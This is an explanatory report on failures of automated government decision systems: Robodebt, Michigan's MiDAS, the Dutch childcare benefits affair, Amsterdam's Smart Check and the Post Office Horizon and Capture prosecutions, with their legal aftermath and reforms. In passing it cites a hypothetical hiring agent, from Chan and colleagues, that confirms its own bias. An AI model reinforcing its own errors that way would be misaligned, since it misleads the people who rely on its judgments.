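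None of these failures happened because the software was hard to understand. Justice Murphy thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many recipients do casual or irregular work, and that averaging would misstate their income. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could have found the fault by hand. Outsiders did not have the rule or the advice about it, and officials had kept both out of the documents that Cabinet and the Ombudsman relied on.

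According to iTnews, the Royal Commission thought more sophisticated AI could have more disastrous effects because of its speed and scale, and because it would be harder to understand where a failure arose. That is close to the graded version of the claim. Robodebt gives it limited support, because the system was easy to understand and this helped little when the people who understood it did not act.

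### Who answered for it

Once the rule was public, it was simple to identify the system that caused the harm. The notices came from Centrelink, and by the end of 2019 the government had stopped defending averaging. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme that June, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes. It took much longer to find out which people were responsible and what the government owed for their conduct.

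The class action began in November 2019. Its lawyers argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million, which the government paid without admitting liability. The settlement paid interest on money taken from recipients and left out almost a third of the class, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021).

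Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful, though he distinguished this from whether they should have known. He wrote that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

He reached that view without many of the relevant documents. The Royal Commission, which the government established in August 2022, published thousands of them, including many that the government had not disclosed in the class action. These documents supported a more serious allegation, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, a claimant must show that a public officer exceeded their legal powers and caused damage, and that the officer knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the lack of power and the likely harm. In September 2024 two recipients, Nathan Knox and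 David Mandell, applied to appeal against the old settlement based on the new evidence. The government agreed to a second settlement a year later, after mediation.

Justice Beach set the first settlement aside and approved the second on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation, including A$35 million that goes to a litigation funder. The rest of the new money covers legal costs and administration. If the government collected more on an averaged debt than a person turned out to owe, that person can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything further. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which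 may result in a larger payment.

About 116,000 people had registered for the settlement by March 2026. One objector warned that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. Another complained that recipients had to prove harm from a period when they were least able to gather evidence. People had made a similar complaint about the original notices. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme started.

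No court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Justice Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its officials' conduct, and that the difficult part would have been proving what individual officials had in mind. The conduct of five senior officials was at issue, four at Human Services and one at Social Services.

That left the National Anti-Corruption Commission, to which the Royal Commission had referred six people in July 2023. The anti-corruption body decided the next year not to investigate because the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and significant new evidence was unlikely, according to its statement quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. After hundreds of people complained, the anti-corruption body's inspector found that its commissioner had committed "officer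 misconduct" by failing to remove himself fully from the decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first*. An investigation began in April 2025 without him.

In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. The findings relied partly on what the two said in the new investigation, so the prediction about new evidence had been wrong. But that testimony is not admissible against them in a criminal trial, and the commission thought a jury could not be sure of their guilt without it, so it did not refer either of them to prosecutors.

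Morrison was one of the four. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that the plan still used averaging and did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings by federal departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, SBS reported in *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The same day, Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the new findings rejected key conclusions of the earlier inquiry. The anti-corruption commission had to decide only whether specific conduct was corrupt, which was a different question from the Royal Commission's. But the two bodies also disagree about how much a minister should have noticed, and neither the settlement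 nor the decision not to prosecute resolves that disagreement.

The cause was knowable in late 2014 and clear to officials by early 2017, but the first findings of corruption against named individuals came in 2026. Neither delay had much to do with the program. Much of the first happened because officials kept warnings from others. The second came from the time that courts and inquiries take, documents that the government did not disclose, and the difficulty of proving what someone knew. An activity log of the kind Chan and colleagues propose for AI agents would have recorded every Robodebt decision without showing who had ignored the lawyers.

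### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would tell people when they use automation, offer a clear way to seek review and publish the rules for experts to check. It also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. In November 2023 the government accepted all of the Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*. The government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman, which the anti-corruption commission considered enough to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct. Neither recommendation on automation had become law by November 2026.

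The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Another benefits system had already unlawfully cancelled the payments of 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, which reported on an Ombudsman's investigation. In 2022 Parliament had required officials to consider a job seeker's individual circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody updated the software to match. The agencies' quality checks missed the error for more than two years, so this time it continued without any official having to hide it.

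Outsiders still find it hard to learn where such systems are used. The information commissioner's office examined the public websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

Since November 2025 an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has set the level of home-care funding for older people. Assessors collect the information but can't override the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. In October 2026 the Ombudsman called the government's handling of the system unreasonable and asked Parliament to let assessors override it. His investigation did not assess whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, and he recommended an independent evaluation, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). The case therefore shows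 the loss of human control more clearly than it shows how many people received too little care.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would put the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation into law. It would require agencies to disclose their use of automation, let people overrule the software in high-risk decisions and provide a fast right of review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support her bill because it was working on its own, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*.

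On 5 November the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, published *Computer Says No*, a report warning that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Its eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent regulator with power to investigate, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. At the time, the House of Representatives was still considering Chaney's bill, and the Attorney-General's Department had not said when it would publish its own draft.

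## Do other welfare fraud systems show the same pattern?

Three other welfare systems help to test whether Robodebt was peculiar to Australia, where a few officials kept a legal warning from Cabinet. Michigan used a program that applied fixed rules to accuse unemployed people of fraud. In the Netherlands, the tax office used a statistical model to choose which childcare claims to check, and parents who failed a check could lose a year's support over a small error. Amsterdam built a risk score for welfare applications, tested it on a limited scale and abandoned it.

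### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, described how it worked in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The judges were deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so they took the plaintiffs' account as true.

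According to that account, the program compared claimants' reports with employer and government records going back as far as six years. One check, similar to Robodebt's, spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If the person had reported no income for any of those weeks, the program treated the gap as fraud.

MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information. Another was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included "I needed the money". The questionnaire did not explain what had raised the suspicion. If she picked certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, the program recorded that she had deliberately misled the agency. Many recipients had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and no longer checked their accounts.

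The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of four times their value. Suppose a waiter earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses his job. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $200 a week. He truthfully reports no income for the other nine weeks and collects $300 in each, or $2,700. If the agency treats all of it as fraud, he owes $2,700 plus a penalty of $10,800. The court mentioned many actual penalties between $10,000 and $50,000.

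The Australian government claimed that people owed money. Michigan made the same claim about its own claimants but also accused them of lying, and comparing pay records can't show what someone intended.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. A state review of some of them found the system wrong 93 per cent of the time, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. The reviewers rejected 20,965 of the 22,427 findings they examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That article attributes the review to the agency and the U.S. Department of Labor, while the Sixth Circuit attributed it to Michigan's Auditor General.

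The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published a fuller count the next summer in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency had by then reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from the period. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those. It also reversed 44 per cent of the other 22,589, in which the program had started the process and an investigator had then looked at the file.

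The second group contradicts the plaintiffs' claim that no human took part before August 2015. It also suggests that adding a person helps less than one might hope, since investigators who started with cases the computer had flagged still accepted thousands of findings that later failed. The investigators may not account for the whole gap between 85 and 44 per cent, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

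These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud, so they don't mean that 85 per cent of the people owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, the person had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for the whole quarter, but the person had not earned them in the weeks she claimed benefits, which is the averaging error again. The agency had an interest in playing down its mistakes, but if its account was right, Michigan's most common error was to treat a discrepancy as deliberate fraud.

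A small check could have exposed the problem early. If staff had rechecked 100 automatic findings in the first month, and those had been as unreliable as the rest, they would have reversed about 85. The agency also had a warning in the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge, which reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). The agency turned off automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch, and the 93 per cent figure came out 16 months after that.

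According to Michigan Public, the fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

### Why so few people could sue

MiDAS fits the description "delayed harm" better than Robodebt does, because a fraud finding in Michigan could go unnoticed until there was money to collect. Kristen Mendyk claimed benefits in 2009 and 2010 and, by her account, first heard in November 2016 that the state considered her a fraudster. Patti Jo Cahoo said she learned of a 2014 finding in December 2015, when the agency denied her new claim, and that she was later evicted because she couldn't pay her rent. The delay came from accounts that went unread and from a collection process that took money when the next tax refund or pay cheque arrived, not from any planning by the system.

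The delay later helped the officials in court. Cahoo, Mendyk and others had sued nineteen agency staff and three contractors. A judge refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left four people with individual claims. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled again, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, this time on evidence instead of allegations. The evidence showed that the agency had sent each of the four a questionnaire and two notices, and had taken nothing from them until months or years later. The judges said that because the four could have appealed in between, no earlier case clearly prohibited what the agency had done. The last two supervisors in the case therefore received qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violate a clearly established right. The court did not decide whether the notices were lawful. The plaintiffs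 settled with the contractors and dropped the case in January 2024, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024).

A second case, against the state itself, went further. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes what happened to the lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it returned the money.

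The state argued first that the plaintiffs had sued too late, and then that nobody could claim damages from it for this kind of wrong. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the moment the state first took someone's property. As a result, Bauserman's claim survived but another plaintiff's did not, and fewer people could share in any settlement, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In 2022 the court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could sue the state for damages.

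The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by the plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. One of the firm's lawyers told Bridge Michigan that they would all recover more than they lost. They are a small fraction of the 49,910 people whose cases the state had reviewed, although the agency was also refunding more than $20.8 million to people after reversing its findings against them.

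Michigan changed its practices before it compensated the people affected. In January 2017 a federal judge stopped the state from collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each one, and the governor signed a law banning fraud findings made without human involvement, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan identified the faulty system within two years and changed the law within four, but no court held an individual official liable.

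### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays working parents an allowance towards childcare, usually in advance, and parents pay the remainder. A statistical model influenced which parents the office investigated, and the office's reading of the law determined what happened to them afterwards.

Amnesty International described the model in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. From 2013 the tax office used a program that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They were not told why an application had scored highly. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office.

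The model could send a parent's file to an official, but any demand for repayment came from the way the office applied the law. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €12,000 and lacked receipts for €400 might owe the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, accepted this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could take account of the costs a parent had paid.

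Some of the harm did not depend on the model. A fraud team at the tax office also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of parents who used them, with little evidence against any particular family. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of one group of these parents, whose payments it had stopped in 2014. Newspaper and television reporters made the affair a national scandal over the next two years.

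The model caused part of the discrimination, but the repayment rule caused most of the financial ruin. If the office had kept the rule and picked files at random, it would still have ruined parents over small errors, though without singling out foreigners. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what each parent could not justify, foreigners would have faced more checks, but few families would have lost their savings or homes.

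Parliament's findings support that division. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in which it blamed the tax office, the legislature and the administrative courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

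About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. The number of applicants doesn't measure the model's error rate, because many had never received a high score and some turned out not to be victims. The government pays every parent it recognises as a victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 it had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 per recognised parent, according to its answers to parliamentary questions, published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised victims, about 60 per cent of whom received the minimum.

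The assessments are almost complete, but some parents are still claiming for further losses, and the government aims to finish by the end of 2027, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. With a flat payment, parents don't have to prove what a debt from ten years ago cost them, but the payment will be too generous for some and too small for others. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July, acknowledged that a Council of State ruling and newspaper reports of possible overcompensation had raised questions in parliament.

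### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started work on a welfare fraud score called Smart Check in 2021, while the childcare affair was still in the news. According to the city's entry in the government's public register of algorithms, Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each application for social assistance to estimate whether it needed further investigation. Enforcement staff then examined the applications it flagged. The immediate harm of a mistake was therefore an unnecessary investigation, which can be intrusive and delay money that someone needs.

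The city trained the model on past cases, a common source of bias. If caseworkers had investigated one group more than another, they would have found more problems in that group, and the model could learn to flag its members more often. To check for this, one can compare how often the model wrongly flags people from different groups. For example, if it flags 150 of 1,000 women with valid applications and 100 of 1,000 men with valid applications, the women are 1.5 times as likely to be investigated needlessly. This can happen even if the model isn't given applicants' sex.

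The city's tests found bias in Smart Check, and its developers revised the model. In the register, the city listed its bias analysis, which covered age, country of birth and nationality, among the advantages of the new approach. It then tried the model on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city had concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough. It gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how the model had assessed real applicants, so outsiders could examine the decision.

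The live trial revealed biases that the earlier tests had missed, probably in part because new applicants differ from the people in old files. A correction that balances the old data may therefore not balance the new data. The trial could show only the biases the city measured, but the city had said in advance that it would use the trial to decide whether the system was better for residents.

Rotterdam had gone further with a similar idea, using a risk score on people already receiving welfare. The score had affected residents for years by the time journalists at Lighthouse Reports published a critical investigation of it in March 2023.

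### What changes with the software

The type of software affected who was harmed and how the harm could be detected. Michigan's fixed rules failed in the same way whenever pay was irregular or a questionnaire went unanswered, so rereading a few dozen files would have exposed the fault. A learned score can treat groups unequally even when each decision looks plausible, so detecting the problem requires comparing groups. The Dutch model is therefore the better example of diffuse harm in the strict sense, although the parents' worst losses were obvious.

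Neither Michigan's program nor the Dutch model chose a goal or planned how to reach one. In both places, as in Australia, the organisation held the records that would have revealed the mistakes, left people to prove their innocence and went on collecting while complaints accumulated. Amsterdam's score was as automated as the Dutch tax office's, but the city limited the consequences of a high score for applicants, measured the results itself and was willing to abandon a project it had worked on for years.

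## Why did courts and institutions believe the computer?

The welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands judged their own accusations, and an outsider usually looked at a case only if the accused person appealed. Britain's state-owned Post Office had to persuade courts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or similar offences after the Horizon accounting software showed money missing, though many of the shortfalls it reported had never existed. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself.

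Robodebt's victims struggled to find anyone who would take responsibility for the harm, whereas courts in the Horizon cases quickly blamed the wrong people for the missing money.

### From proof to presumption

English law once set a stricter test for prosecutors who relied on computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party relying on it showed that there was no reason to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the wording.

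Proving that a computer was working properly was easier than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills were working. She knew how they operated but was not a computer expert.

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, provisionally proposed abolishing section 69 without replacing it (Christie, 2023). Prosecutors supported the proposal. The Post Office (1995) replied that the section was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", and a covering letter to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995) referred to "much needed reforms". The Law Commission confirmed its advice in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, which section 69 did little to catch. It also worried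 about witnesses who had a printout from someone else's system but could not vouch for how the system worked.

The government concluded that the commission's proposals would simplify the law and let courts admit more evidence, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1998). Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working correctly.

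The presumption was much older than computers. Courts had long applied it to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights, and the Law Commission's statement of it, quoted in the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), refers to "mechanical instruments". A broken speedometer usually keeps giving bad readings, but a program can contain a fault from the start that shows only after a rare sequence of events, so it may be right thousands of times before and after the one error that matters. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) conclude that neither section 69 nor the presumption reflects how software behaves.

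### How Horizon created shortfalls

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run branches under contract. Horizon, the computer system that the Post Office bought from the company that became Fujitsu Services, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Sub-postmasters regularly counted what was there, and if the count was lower, the Post Office demanded that they pay the difference. Any fault that raised the expected figure therefore looked the same as missing money.

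In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to stick while the user was recording the delivery, and further presses of the enter key recorded it again, four times in all. Horizon then showed that the branch should have £32,000, which left it £24,000 short although no money was missing. An earlier fault, known as the Callendar Square bug, stopped terminals within a branch from copying data to each other, so staff could enter a single transfer more than once. Fujitsu's engineers could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

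A sub-postmaster with a shortfall she couldn't explain could pay it herself, argue with a helpline that often told callers nobody else was having trouble, or sign accounts stating that the money was there so that the branch could open the next day. Signing those accounts was false accounting. Many people pleaded guilty to it, so no court tested the computer evidence against them. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, said that she watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

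### Why defendants could not rebut it

To overturn the presumption, a defendant needs some evidence that the computer may have gone wrong. A sub-postmaster had only what appeared on her screen and printouts. The evidence that could have helped her was in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which recorded faults its engineers had found, and in detailed transaction data that the Post Office could request and she could not. If she asked for these records, the prosecution could reply that she had given no reason to suspect a fault, but she needed the records to give one. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* makes the same criticism of the rule.

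Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, got further than most in challenging Horizon. Her defence hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for Horizon data and fault records, but received only some of them. The jury heard about the Callendar Square bug, but the prosecution maintained that it had not affected her branch. The jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. One of the Post Office's lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

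The Post Office also used results like this to defend Horizon against later challenges, citing its victories in court as a sign that the software worked. Chan and colleagues' imaginary hiring agent could confirm its own bias similarly, but Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, and the Post Office relied on its legal department to win the cases it cited.

The presumption was only partly to blame. English prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might undermine their case. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of, and that the Post Office should not use him again. People convicted partly on his evidence learned of that advice only during their appeals, about seven years later.

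### Reliable in general, wrong in this case

The Post Office often defended Horizon by pointing to the enormous number of transactions it handled correctly. This was largely true, but it was the wrong measure. About 11,000 branches operating for 15 years make roughly 2 million branch-months. If, to use an invented rate, a software fault created a false shortfall in one branch-month in every 5,000, Horizon would be free of such faults in 99.98 per cent of branch-months, and a witness could honestly call it reliable. It would also have produced about 400 false shortfalls, enough for years of court cases.

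A jury needs to know how likely it is that a reported shortfall is false. That depends on how often money really goes missing, so the table below varies that rate and keeps the software's fault rate the same.

| Branch-months with a real loss (invented) | Real losses | False shortfalls | Share of all shortfalls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | about 400 | 17 per cent |
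| 1 in 5,000 | about 400 | about 400 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 100 | about 400 | 80 per cent |

Even in the top row, a jury that convicted on the shortfall alone would be blaming the defendant for a loss that never happened in one case out of six. Some real losses come from miscounted notes or thefts by staff or customers, so the chance that the defendant stole the money is below five in six. The more honest sub-postmasters are, the more likely it is that any given shortfall came from the software.

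Real faults wouldn't be spread this evenly, since one bug might hit the same branch month after month. Courts also rarely know the rates. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, doubts how another response to the Ministry of Justice used Bayes' law, the rule of probability behind this kind of calculation. But a court doesn't need exact rates to see that a shortfall alone is weak evidence of theft, and that it should look for independent evidence, such as unexplained deposits in the defendant's bank account.

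### How the convictions came undone

The records came out only because of a civil case. More than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office, which spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, argued that this judgment and an earlier one in the same case showed that the presumption was unsafe and unjustified.

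In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof, much as Centrelink did with its debt letters. The judges upheld the other three because those cases did not depend on Horizon.

Individual appeals were slow, and many people were reluctant to go back to court. In May 2024 Parliament quashed almost all the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with one Act, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own soon afterwards. Neither parliament examined individual cases. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people, and judged it better than leaving hundreds of innocent people to wait.

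The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, on human impact and compensation, in July 2025. He found that some senior Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair. He left questions of blame to a later volume. A criminal investigation led by the Metropolitan Police was still going on in June 2026.

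By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Most of those compensated had never faced a criminal charge. Many had covered false shortfalls out of their own savings, and some had lost their branches. These harms were more diffuse than the trials, because a sub-postmaster who paid £600 to balance the books had little reason to tell anyone and no way to know how many others were doing the same.

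### The Capture convictions

Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a simpler accounting program that the Post Office supplied from 1992. Patricia Owen, who managed a branch near Canterbury, pleaded not guilty to theft after shortfalls appeared there. In 1997 a computing consultancy hired by her solicitors reported several faults in Capture that users might not notice. The Crown Court convicted her anyway on 12 June 1998, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

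Section 69 was still in force at the time, but it did not protect her, and bringing it back unchanged might not protect someone in her position today.

The CCRC referred her case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025 and has since referred two more Capture cases, those of Stephen Marston and Narinder Aujla. Marston believed the software was reliable when, according to the CCRC, shortfalls of £5,000 to £10,000 appeared soon after he installed it. Aujla, whose referral the CCRC announced in November 2026, spent four months in prison over £10,000. He had already covered smaller shortfalls with his own money, and the total grew when he followed the helpline's advice to carry larger ones over to the next week.

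These convictions remain in dispute. Kroll, a consultancy hired by the government, found in 2024 a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls, but this does not show that it caused the shortfalls in these cases. The Post Office has opposed the appeals. In June 2026 an influential advisory group told it that there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe (Computer Weekly, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

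The CCRC has received 40 applications about convictions from before Horizon. It has referred four and turned down 21, and it was still reviewing 12 in November 2026. The other three were withdrawn or turned out to be covered by the 2024 Act. Since the 2024 Act does not cover Capture, each applicant has to show something about their own case, often with few surviving papers. The base-rate problem makes this harder, because proof that a program sometimes reported false losses is only weak evidence that a particular loss was false. The government announced an independent investigation into other pre-Horizon software in October 2026.

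### Do people trust automated advice too much?

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the others. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed its advice about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

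Officials may be no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged a case after seeing a prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, including the last, which tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The results don't rule out that people trusted both too much.

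A technical fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created the best real-world test of whether people follow a computer's errors. The hotline used software that gave each family a risk score, and the fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

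A juror in a Horizon case had no independent information to check the computer's figures against. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, but the Post Office hid Horizon's mistakes. None of these experiments reproduced a criminal trial, so they can't show how much a jury's faith in computers contributed to convictions. Together, they suggest that people can catch a program's errors if they have other information to check it against, so access to records matters more than warnings to be sceptical.

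### Should the rule change?

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, giving Horizon as its first example, and excluding evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. This boundary is awkward because a breathalyser also runs software that turns a sensor's signal into a number, and nobody outside the manufacturer can easily check the calculation.

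The ministry worried mainly about the number of cases affected. Computer evidence is common in fraud and sexual offence cases, and in driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. If every driver could demand proof that a speed camera's software worked correctly, prosecutors would need experts and time they don't have, and guilty people could take advantage of the delay. Broad reform might therefore weaken many sound prosecutions to prevent a few bad ones.

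Lawyers and computer scientists who want reform have responded with a narrower proposal. A 2020 paper from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies recommends that a party relying on a computer system first disclose its known errors and how the organisation manages and fixes them. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those records were missing or raised doubts. Competent operators already keep such records, so the burden in a routine case should be modest. Defendants would also no longer need the error log to justify asking for it. A prosecutor could still hide the log and lie about it, but a specific duty to disclose it would make that harder to excuse as an oversight.

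In their research project's *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) say section 69 and the presumption are both outdated now that parts of the justice system use machine learning to estimate probabilities. They also warn that reform will fail unless the government pays for it. A bug in the courts service's own software caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

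The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. The government that ran it has since left office, and the official web page still lists the summary as to come "in due course". The Home Office has announced plans to let police use AI to sort and summarise the material they collect, because an average fraud case now contains over 4 million documents, according to its *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Defendants may then depend on AI to find the records that would cast doubt on the computer evidence against them.

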